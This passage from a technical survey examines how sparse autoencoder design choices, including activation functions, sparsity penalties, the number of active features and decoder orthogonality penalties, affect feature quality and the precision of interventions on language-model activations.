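To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They compared this with movement along random directions and with copies of the SAEs trained for longer without new features. Hedging fell sharply as width grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but it remained at every width they tested, and the wider dictionaries had more absorption. Later sections cover attempts to escape this trade-off by nesting dictionaries or pushing decoder directions apart.

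### Do SAEs find natural units?

Calling these four problems failures assumes that a correct set of concepts exists and that training misses it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) questioned whether SAEs can find such a set. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further.

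Researchers tested completeness by inserting features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they held information it had missed. Others duplicated information it already had, and some of these resembled several of its features at once, as expected if they were compositions of those features.

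They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke the direction of an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If later layers use these parts separately, steering towards Einstein would also steer towards Germany. The parts often resembled features from smaller SAEs.

Standard training also doesn't produce a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Only 42% of features had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. For an SAE with 131,000 features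 trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many features without a counterpart still had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, so a clear meaning doesn't show that another run would find the same feature.

These results come from language-model activations, so they apply directly to the SAEs that people use for editing. They show that training doesn't always produce the same dictionary, but the model could still have natural units that training fails to find. Paulo and Belrose attributed the disagreement between dictionaries to the many local optima of the loss. ReLU SAEs with the usual penalty agreed more than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, and longer training increased agreement.

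Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though they compared only decoder directions. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and prediction. Together, the unstable features occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, but different seeds seem to divide that region differently. Editing one of these features would then mean moving along a direction that another seed would not have produced.

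*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet scores on targeted probe perturbation stayed close to the reference throughout. SAEs that share few features can therefore do about equally well on this test, which ablates features in groups.

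### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that natural units exist and that larger SAEs find more of them. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, which they call atoms, and that the activation determines which atoms are present and how strongly. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough combinations and strengths, any exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K active features, and one with fewer than M features in total must sometimes use at least 2K. The condition on strengths rules out composition, because if redness and squareness vary separately, a single "red square" direction can't reproduce every mixture of the two.

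Under their recovery principle, an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones, provided that it allows the right number of active features and that training gets reasonably close to the lowest possible loss. The guarantee covers any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, where m is the SAE's width. This guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms covered is proportional to √m, which is only about 360 for an SAE of width 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. However, Cui, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true concepts unless these are extremely sparse.

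Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. Around 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to absorption will return in larger dictionaries. This happened with a feature for words starting with "a". At width 512 it fired on 96% of words starting with "ab", at width 2,048 on 24%, and at width 131,072 on 95%. At widths in between, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each taken over part of the general direction. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, so the limit on active features may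 have caused it.

If language models behave the same way, much of the mixing that Leask and colleagues found could come from dictionaries with too few features, or too few active at once. Peng and colleagues also ran the decomposition in the opposite direction, breaking a feature from a small SAE into features from their largest one, such as those for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. Since features from either size of SAE can be decomposed into features from the other, decomposition alone can't show which are the basic units.

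They have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, which they name as a natural next step. The evidence from language models so far goes against the theory, since absorption was worse at 65,000 features than at 16,000. Agreement between seeds also fell with width in the one embedding model for which they compared seeds, from 92% at 512 features to 55% at 32,768. This drop can be consistent with the theory if the extra features are rare atoms that neither run has recovered reliably, and the features that persisted across widths were usually the more common ones.

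Passing all of these tests still wouldn't show that the features support targeted edits. For a general concept and a specific one that implies it, the theorem guarantees features that fire at the right times, but it doesn't determine their directions. The specific feature's direction could be h − λg for some positive λ, with the general feature's value raised to compensate. Ablating the specific feature would then strengthen the general concept. Matched features can also differ in their effects. Two unit directions with a cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, share only 49% of their squared length, and the remaining 51% could affect different concepts.

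## What do the sparsity penalty and the activation function change?

The encoder computes a pre-activation, Wx + b, for each feature, and the activation function converts it into the feature's value. A new activation function or sparsity penalty can change the decoder directions, and therefore which concepts an edit affects. Alternatively, it may change only the feature values, which determine how far an ablation or a clamp moves the model's activation along the same directions.

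The table applies four activation functions to the same pre-activations: 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −2.5.

| Activation function | Rule | Feature values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | zero the negative numbers | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | zero everything up to the threshold | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | keep the two largest | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | keep the two largest, ignoring sign | 3.0, 0, 0, −2.5 |

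### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The original design combines ReLU with the L1 penalty, which is λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) when decoder directions have length 1. The aim is to have few active features, but a small change in a feature's value usually leaves the number of active features the same, so that number gives training no useful gradient. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the values instead, which does have one. However, the sum also falls when an active feature gets weaker, so the trained autoencoder underestimates how strongly each concept is present. This bias is called shrinkage.

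Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate the sparsity penalty's effect with a single feature. Suppose the activation is a·f and the reconstruction is z·f. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 1 gets the value 0.5, and a concept of strength 3 gets 2.5.

The missing 0.5 ends up in the reconstruction error, which the experimenter adds back after an edit. The next table shows how this affects edits of the activation f, assuming that the concept's greatest strength in training was 3.

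| Edit | Result without shrinkage | Result with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the feature | 0 | 0.5f |
| Clamp to twice the training maximum | 6f | 5.5f |
| Add the direction three times | 4f | 4f |

Shrinkage affects ablation most, because half of the concept stays in place. A slightly higher multiple would make up for the weaker clamp. Adding the direction doesn't use the feature's value, so shrinkage doesn't affect it.

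*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured shrinkage in a toy network that compresses 32 input properties into 8 dimensions. Bal kept each SAE's choice of active features and refitted only their values. In an L1 SAE with about four active features, refitting raised the values by 22.5% on average and cut the squared error by 91%. With that much shrinkage, ablating a typical feature would leave about 18% of its contribution behind.

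One remedy is to change the penalty's shape during training. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) introduced p-annealing, in which the penalty is the sum of zᵢᵖ and p falls from 1 towards 0. Activations of 4 and 0.25 add 4 and 0.25 to the penalty at p = 1, but 1.15 and 0.87 at p = 0.1. Late in training, a strong feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a weak one, and shrinking it reduces the penalty only slightly. All the weights continue to train as p falls, so the directions can change too. The evaluation used models trained on board games and measured how well the features captured the state of the board, which tests detection but not editing.

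### Separating detection from strength

The value of an L1 feature has two jobs: it shows whether a concept is present and how strongly. Gated SAEs compute these separately:

gᵢ = 1 if (W_g(x − c) + b_g)ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

zᵢ = gᵢ · ReLU(W_m(x − c) + b_m)ᵢ

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate's positive pre-activations, so it doesn't push zᵢ down. Because the gate is a step function, the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a loss term that trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct x through a frozen copy of the decoder. The two encoders use the same directions and differ only in scale and bias.

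In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs showed no shrinkage and often needed only half as many active features to reconstruct equally well. To find out why, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took L1 SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, froze their directions, and refitted only a scale and a shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gain, so most of the improvement must have come from different encoder and decoder directions.

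Those directions reconstruct activations better, but they may not be more modular. Human raters who didn't know which SAE a feature came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable. Gated features scored slightly higher, but the difference was statistically inconclusive (p = 0.06). The researchers didn't try any edits, and they noted that their tests didn't show whether the features were causally meaningful.

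JumpReLU gets a similar result with one encoder and a separate threshold θᵢ for each feature:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise, where u = Wx + b

Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 2.0 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference from other directions. With ReLU, the feature fires in both cases. Lowering the bias by 0.3 stops it from firing when the concept is absent, but also reduces the correct value to 1.7. A threshold that zeroes pre-activations below 0.5 stops the same error and keeps the correct value at 2.0. Ablating the feature then removes the concept's full strength wherever the feature fires. However, the threshold would also zero a weak instance of the concept with a pre-activation of 0.4, leaving it in the reconstruction error, where ablation wouldn't remove it.

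In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues directly penalized the number of active features. They trained the thresholds with an estimated gradient that uses only pre-activations close to the threshold. The penalty provides no gradient for the other weights, so these are trained only to reconstruct. Sparsity can still affect the feature directions, but only by changing which features take part in the reconstruction.

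On Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Raters found all three kinds similarly interpretable. As with Gated SAEs, the gain was in reconstruction at a fixed L0, and containment was not tested.

### Fixing the number of active features

TopK SAEs keep the k largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so they need no sparsity penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this design to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Without a penalty there is no shrinkage. When Bal refitted the values of a TopK SAE, they changed by only 0.05% on average.

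Gao and colleagues also found that TopK features fire less often on irrelevant text. They described each GPT-2 Small feature with short token patterns and measured how well the patterns predicted when it fired. The patterns predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK features as for ReLU features, with only slightly more false predictions.

However, TopK makes ablation less consistent, because whether a feature fires also depends on the pre-activations of other features. Suppose k = 2 and a past-tense feature has a pre-activation of 3 in two sentences. If the other features are at 5 and 1, it ranks second and has the value 3. If they are at 5 and 4, it ranks third and has the value 0. Ablating the feature removes past tense from the first sentence but has no effect on the second, although its pre-activation indicates past tense equally strongly in both.

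BatchTopK relaxes the limit by keeping the b·k largest pre-activations across a batch of b tokens, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking. With a threshold of 2.5, the past-tense feature would have the value 3 in both sentences. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average L0, but doesn't assess interpretability directly.

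### One feature for two opposite concepts

All of these functions set negative pre-activations to zero. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each solve a version of the same problem: given a pre-activation u, find the z ≥ 0 that minimizes

½(u − z)² + λR(z)

If R is the value of z, the solution subtracts λ from u, which is shrinkage again. If R counts active features, the solution leaves u unchanged when u is at least √(2λ). If R only limits the number of active features to k, the solution is TopK. Because z can't be negative, an SAE needs two features with opposite directions to represent both ends of a scale, such as male and female.

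AbsTopK drops this restriction and keeps the k pre-activations furthest from zero. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a single feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". Ablating it would remove gender from either word, and reversing its sign would swap one for the other.

Bal's toy network shows what can go wrong when features can't take negative values. It stored some pairs of properties in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. For two of these pairs, a TopK SAE learned a single feature for both properties. The feature fired for one property and never for the other, whose direction was almost exactly opposite to the feature's. Ablating the feature had no effect on that second property, but moving the activation backwards along the feature's direction raised it 200 to 310 times as much as it changed the other properties on average. AbsTopK would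 presumably give the feature a negative value in these cases and make ablation work, but Bal did not test it.

AbsTopK risks combining two unrelated concepts in one feature, as it would for the toy network's paired properties, which were independent rather than opposite in meaning. Ablating such a feature would remove whichever concept was present, so an experimenter who wanted to remove only one would have to check the sign first. Steering towards one would also push against the other, but this would happen with any SAE, because the network itself uses one direction for both.

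Zhu and colleagues compared the designs on two layers each of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The TopK and AbsTopK SAEs had the same width and k, so the comparison between them is controlled, with matched L0, but the JumpReLU SAEs used settings from earlier work. Averaged over the eight layers, AbsTopK scored 0.25 on spurious correlation removal and TopK scored 0.19. On targeted probe perturbation, AbsTopK scored 0.32 and TopK scored 0.26. AbsTopK was ahead on both tests at every layer. The gap was smaller on RAVEL, where AbsTopK averaged 0.69 and TopK averaged 0.67, and TopK was ahead at two of the eight layers.

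They also steered the two larger models to behave more safely. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Before steering, Qwen3-4B scored 17.0 on HarmBench and Gemma-2-2B scored 19.0.

| Model and layer | HarmBench score, TopK | HarmBench score, AbsTopK | Points lost on MMLU, TopK | Points lost on MMLU, AbsTopK |
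|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

AbsTopK made the models slightly safer and did less general damage in all four cases. This is some of the most direct evidence that an activation function can affect edits. But MMLU would not detect a specific side effect, such as a change of tone, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

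Comparing SAEs of equal width may also favor AbsTopK, because a feature that can be negative can replace up to two ordinary features. Ablating a fixed number of features can therefore remove more. Spurious correlation removal often targets gender, which suits a two-sided feature especially well. A comparison with TopK SAEs of twice the width, with twice as many features ablated, would show how much of AbsTopK's lead comes from its two-sided features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends two-sided features to Gated SAEs.

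### Measuring distance instead of direction

The designs so far all compute a feature's pre-activation as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a feature's boundary between firing and not firing is usually flat. That suits a concept that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. SpADE, which *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) introduced, is built for concepts that need curved boundaries and for concepts that need different numbers of active features. It gives each feature a reference point in activation space and computes

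z = sparsemax(−λ·d(x, W))

where d(x, W) lists the distances from x to the reference points. Sparsemax subtracts one common number from all its inputs and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the values add up to 1. For λ = 1 and distances of 1, 1.5 and 3, the feature values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

SpADE makes fewer assumptions about the shape of a concept, but it does assume that distance separates concepts. Because its values add up to 1, each reconstruction is a weighted average of the decoder vectors (apart from the constant c), not a combination of independent directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as treating concepts as points instead of directions.

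Changing one value breaks that average. If we ablate the feature with the value 0.75, the remaining values add up to only 0.25, which never happens in training. Raising the other feature to 1 would restore the total, but that is a second edit. Clamping a feature to five times its training maximum also makes little sense, because no value can exceed 1. Moving weight from one feature to another, as in a swap, fits the design better. Mueller and colleagues included SpADE in their steering tests, which a later section covers.

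### Too few or too many active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that each dataset and dictionary width has a correct L0, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, without treating any value of L0 as incorrect.

Their smallest experiment had five concepts with perpendicular directions. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK SAE recovered all five directions. When the researchers set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the features for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present,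 those four features took on a negative amount of its direction.

The cause is the same as in hedging, where a dictionary has too few features. Here the dictionary is wide enough, but too few of its features can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two perpendicular concepts and one active feature per input. The first concept occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. A feature with the pure direction (1, 0) misses the second concept whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. A direction proportional to (0.6, 0.4) lowers the error to 0.154.

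The mixed direction makes edits worse. When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and ablating the mixed feature leaves about (0.31, −0.46). Nearly a third of the target concept remains, and the edit has added a negative amount of the second concept, which was absent.

They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more than k concepts. The proof assumes a TopK SAE that has no biases and whose encoder and decoder share weights. It requires only that the concepts sometimes occur together, but in the five-concept experiment the mixing disappeared when the concepts were uncorrelated. The biases in the trained SAEs may explain the difference.

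In a larger experiment, with 50 concepts of which 11 were present on average, the researchers set L0 to 5, 11 and 18. Only an L0 of 11 gave the right directions. At an L0 of 18 many features were still correct, but at 5 all of them were mixed. Yet the SAE with mixed features had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary when it was also limited to an L0 of 5 (4.88). The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on a plot of error against L0. Training that started with L0 too high and lowered it to 11 still found the correct features, but training that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

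Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the overlap between decoder directions. Directions overlap when many features contain some of the same concept. In the toy data, the overlap, measured as the average absolute cosine, was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes restricted to a few features also worked best near that point. Most of the published SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

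The overlap is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one, since for one layer of Gemma it barely changed over a wide range of L0 values above 200. JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved alike at low L0, which suggests that L0 matters more there than the choice between them. At high L0, JumpReLU had less overlap and better probe results, possibly because it can set a separate threshold for each feature.

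Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, because steering with a mixed feature would activate many concepts at once. They didn't test this with edits. Gao and colleagues provide some indirect support: they ablated single features and measured whether the effect was concentrated on a few output tokens. The effects became more concentrated as L0 rose, until L0 came close to the number of dimensions in the activation. An effect on few tokens isn't always an effect on one concept, but the result suggests that very sparse SAEs are not the best for editing.

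Bal's toy SAEs show that setting L0 too high can make features worse. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered all 22 of the properties that the network represented well, and L1 recovered 77% of them. With k = 13, TopK recovered only 11%, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. That k is extreme, since the activations have only 8 dimensions. The 11% figure is also unstable, as a later run with different numerical settings recovered 18 of the 22. In that run, a typical ablation changed its target property 134 times as much as it changed the other properties on average at k = 4, and 68 times as much at k = 13.

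### What this can do for modularity

None of these designs penalizes overlap between features. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the decoder directions had a cosine of 0.6, so ablating a feature with the value 2 lowered the reading along the other direction by 1.2. If shrinkage had reduced that value to 1.5, the ablation would have removed less of its target and lowered the other reading by 0.9. The side effect is 60% of the intended effect in both cases, so correcting a feature's value lets ablation remove more of its target but doesn't make it more selective.

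The incentive for absorption also remains. Replacing two active features with one lowers a penalty on how many are active, and under TopK it frees a place for another concept. Penalizing or limiting the number of active features removes the incentive for partial absorption, in which both features stay active, but not for full absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU.

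The most plausible benefits are therefore more complete ablations, because feature values aren't shrunk, and more consistent ablations, because thresholds don't depend on competing features. Two-sided features may also help with concepts that have real opposites. A suitable L0 could improve containment more, because it can stop training from mixing correlated concepts into the decoder directions. But it reduces overlap only where the wrong L0 caused it. Any further reduction would need a loss that acts directly on the decoder directions.

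## Does pushing decoder directions apart isolate edits?

In the two-dimensional example, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, so removing 2 units of f₁ lowers the reading along f₂ by 1.2. If the cosine were 0.1, the same ablation would lower the reading by only 0.2. An obvious remedy is to add an SAE loss term that penalizes overlap between decoder directions.

Such a term changes the SAE but not the language model, whose later layers still read the activation as before. It can therefore remove overlap that SAE training created, for example through absorption or a low L0, but not overlap in the model's own directions. Suppose the model stores two concepts along f₁ and f₂, and a penalty turns the second decoder direction to (0, 1). An input with only the second concept, at strength 1, has the activation (0.6, 0.8). To reconstruct it, the first feature must now take the value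 0.6 although its concept is absent, so the overlap has moved from the decoder directions to the feature values. Ablating the first feature then lowers the reading along f₂ from 1 to 0.64, on an input where the edit should have done nothing.

### Penalizing the nearest neighbor

Designers first wanted nearly perpendicular directions for a different reason. There are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a sum of directions, and *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) cites an argument by Till that an SAE may miss the true ones unless its directions are close to orthogonal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, turned the idea into a penalty aimed at absorption and composition. At each training step they shuffle the features into chunks, find each feature's nearest neighbor within its chunk, and add a multiple of

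average over all features i of (largest cos(fᵢ, fⱼ) among the other features j in the chunk)²

In the toy model of absorption, the specific feature's direction is g + h, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the general feature's direction g. The penalty is therefore about 0.5 for each of the two features under full absorption, and zero for the correct directions.

Comparing every pair of features would take time proportional to the square of the dictionary's width. Comparing features only within chunks of 8,192 takes time proportional to the width. A dictionary of 65,536 features has eight chunks, so two near-duplicates share a chunk about one time in eight. Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, and training then took 4–11% longer than for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

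The SAEs had 65,536 features and were trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 70, the penalty cut absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with BatchTopK, and raised the score on spurious correlation removal (SCR) by 6%. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and the features were about as easy to describe as BatchTopK's.

The drop in composition is weak evidence. The researchers measured it by training a meta-SAE on the decoder directions and recording how much of their variance it explained. Directions spread almost at random are hard to compress, so the penalty improves this score whether or not each feature matches one concept. On a later layer of the same model, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbor averaged 0.35 for BatchTopK and 0.11 for OrtSAE, compared with about 0.09 expected for random directions. The absorption result is more informative because its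 test checks which features fire on words with a known first letter.

One example suggests how this could help isolate edits. A BatchTopK feature fired only on the word "Queen", but its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general. Ablating the BatchTopK feature would remove both parts, while ablating the OrtSAE feature for "Queen" should leave the royalty part in place. OrtSAE's gains were smaller on the benchmarks that involve edits. It improved modestly on targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and did about as well as BatchTopK on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a city can change while others stay fixed.

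### Penalizing directions that others can rebuild

A feature can be redundant without having a close neighbor. The direction (g + h + k)/√3, where g, h and k are perpendicular, has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them, yet the three together rebuild it exactly. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalizes this kind of redundancy by training a much smaller meta-SAE alongside the main one. If the meta-SAE reconstructs the direction fᵢ as f̂ᵢ, the main SAE pays

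pᵢ = exp(−‖fᵢ − f̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

averaged over all features and multiplied by a weight. The constant σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades. With σ² = 1, a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds with a squared error of 0.1 costs 0.90, and one with an error of 0.9 costs 0.41. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps in which the meta-SAE catches up.

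Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large with 20,480 main features and 1,800 meta-features. With the best settings, the average absolute correlation between two features' activations fell by 7.5%. Interpretability scores rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but reconstruction error grew by 9.3%. A stronger penalty increased the error further and raised the correlations above those of the ordinary SAE. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their shared geometry reflected real structure in the data. Results on Gemma 2 9B were less certain because those SAEs had not fully converged.

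In the Gemma SAE, one ordinary feature covered both edible cookies and browser cookies. Joint training produced one feature for the food and two for the web sense. Someone could then suppress talk of baking without affecting browser cookies, although suppressing browser cookies would require ablating both web features. Levinson did not test such edits, so the evidence covers only when features fire and how well a description fits them.

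### Taking activity into account

Both penalties treat a feature that fires constantly like one that almost never fires. C²R, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *C2R*, also looks at the feature values across a batch of inputs. Write ‖Zᵢ‖ for the square root of the sum of feature i's squared values over the batch, and let j be the feature whose direction is nearest to fᵢ. The penalty is

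average over all features i of cos(fᵢ, fⱼ)² · (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

with negative cosines counted as zero. To see why the batch matters, take 100 inputs from the toy model: 20 contain only the general concept, 5 contain both concepts, and each concept has strength 1 when present. All decoder directions have length 1.

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of feature values (L1) | 30 | 27.1 |
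| ‖Z‖ of the general feature | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| ‖Z‖ of the specific feature | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Sum of the two norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| Squared cosine of the directions | 0 | 0.5 |

The L1 penalty rewards absorption, while the sum of norms penalizes it. The norms alone would not be enough, because a small amount of absorption would still lower their sum. Jin and colleagues show that the sum increases with absorption only above a threshold, which is one third in this example. The squared cosine fixes this problem because it is zero when the directions are perpendicular. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of the absorbing pairs were above the threshold.

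C²R also puts less pressure on rare features, whose norms are small. In SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, 0.9% of C²R's features never fired, compared with 4.6% of OrtSAE's. The next table compares four designs on that layer at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and don't penalize angles. The first two columns are averages over five training runs.

| Design | Cosine with nearest neighbor | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
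|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.0045 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.0061 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.0226 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.0370 |

Spacing between decoder directions does not seem to be what makes ablations clean. Matryoshka SAEs have closer neighbors than OrtSAE and C²R, the two designs with the best spacing, yet score highest on both tests. C²R's TPP score is also nearly four times OrtSAE's, although their spacing is almost the same. Absorption matches the order of the edit scores better than spacing does, but four designs are too few to establish a pattern. A later section examines how reliable SCR is. All the TPP scores are small. In OrtSAE, ablating a class's features lowered the accuracy of that class's probe by only 0.6 percentage points more than it lowered the accuracy of the other classes' probes. On RAVEL,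 C²R did no better than BatchTopK.

Decoder directions can spread apart even without a penalty on the angles between them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that penalizing the squared size of an SAE's weights made the decoder directions of TopK SAEs more orthogonal than random directions when k was 80 or more. The same penalty raised the steering success rate at k = 40, below that range, so the gain did not require directions more orthogonal than random. Interpretability still correlated only weakly with steering success, with the correlation rising from 0.06 to 0.14.

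### A theorem about overlap and side effects

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) makes the most direct argument that orthogonal directions isolate edits. It measures overlap by coherence, μ, the average squared cosine between different decoder directions. Coherence is zero if all directions are orthogonal, and 0.36 for two directions with a cosine of 0.6.

They assume that the activation x is an exact weighted sum of n concepts' directions, x = DZ. The columns of D are these decoder directions, each of length 1, and Z lists the concepts' strengths. Ideally, a matrix A would turn Z itself into logits, and softmax would turn these into probabilities. But the model has only x, so it estimates each concept's strength by taking the dot product of x with that concept's direction. This gives DᵀDZ instead of Z.

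An edit adds δ to the strength of concept j. Let Y be the output probabilities if the model could read Z exactly, and Ŷ the probabilities that result from the dot products. The theorem states that, averaged over all features j,

E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² · E‖(DᵀD − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² · δ²(n − 1)μ

where E is an average over inputs, I is the identity matrix, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

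The proof starts with the difference in logits after the edit, which is A(DᵀD − I)(Z + δeⱼ), where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Softmax at least halves the length of any difference in logits, which gives a factor of ¼ after squaring. Separating the part due to Z from the part due to the edit introduces a factor of 2. The edit's part is δ times the cosine of fⱼ with each other direction, and averaging the squares over all features gives δ²(n − 1)μ. In the two-dimensional example, δ is −2 and this term is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, the square of the 1.2 by which the other reading fell.

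The first term is there even without an edit, because overlapping directions also distort the readings of an unedited activation. Miller and colleagues work out the case in which K concepts are present at a time, with independent strengths that have mean zero and variance σ². The bound then becomes

½‖A‖²(n − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²)

If K = 20 and the edit is about as large as a typical strength (δ = σ), 20/21 of the bound comes from misreading that existed before the edit. Ordinary SAE features also don't fit the mean-zero assumption, because their values can't be negative.

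### Swapping names in math problems

To test the idea, Miller and colleagues inserted an SAE with 65,536 features, at most 20 of them active per token, into Gemma 2 2B after layer 13 of 26. They first trained the SAE on math problems with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder directions, weighted by λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. They then froze the decoder and trained the encoder together with low-rank updates to the language model's attention weights. The later layers received only the SAE's output, with no reconstruction error added back.

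The test used 12 features for male first names. The researchers inserted one of the names into a word problem. Wherever that name's feature fired, they set it to zero and set another name's feature to 200. Testing each of the 12 names with all 11 replacements in 30 problems gave 3,960 cases. A successful edit changes the name in the model's written solution without changing the arithmetic.

The replacement name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared. The share of problems solved correctly stayed between 60.1% and 65.8% across all the penalties and feature values tested, and didn't differ significantly between penalties.

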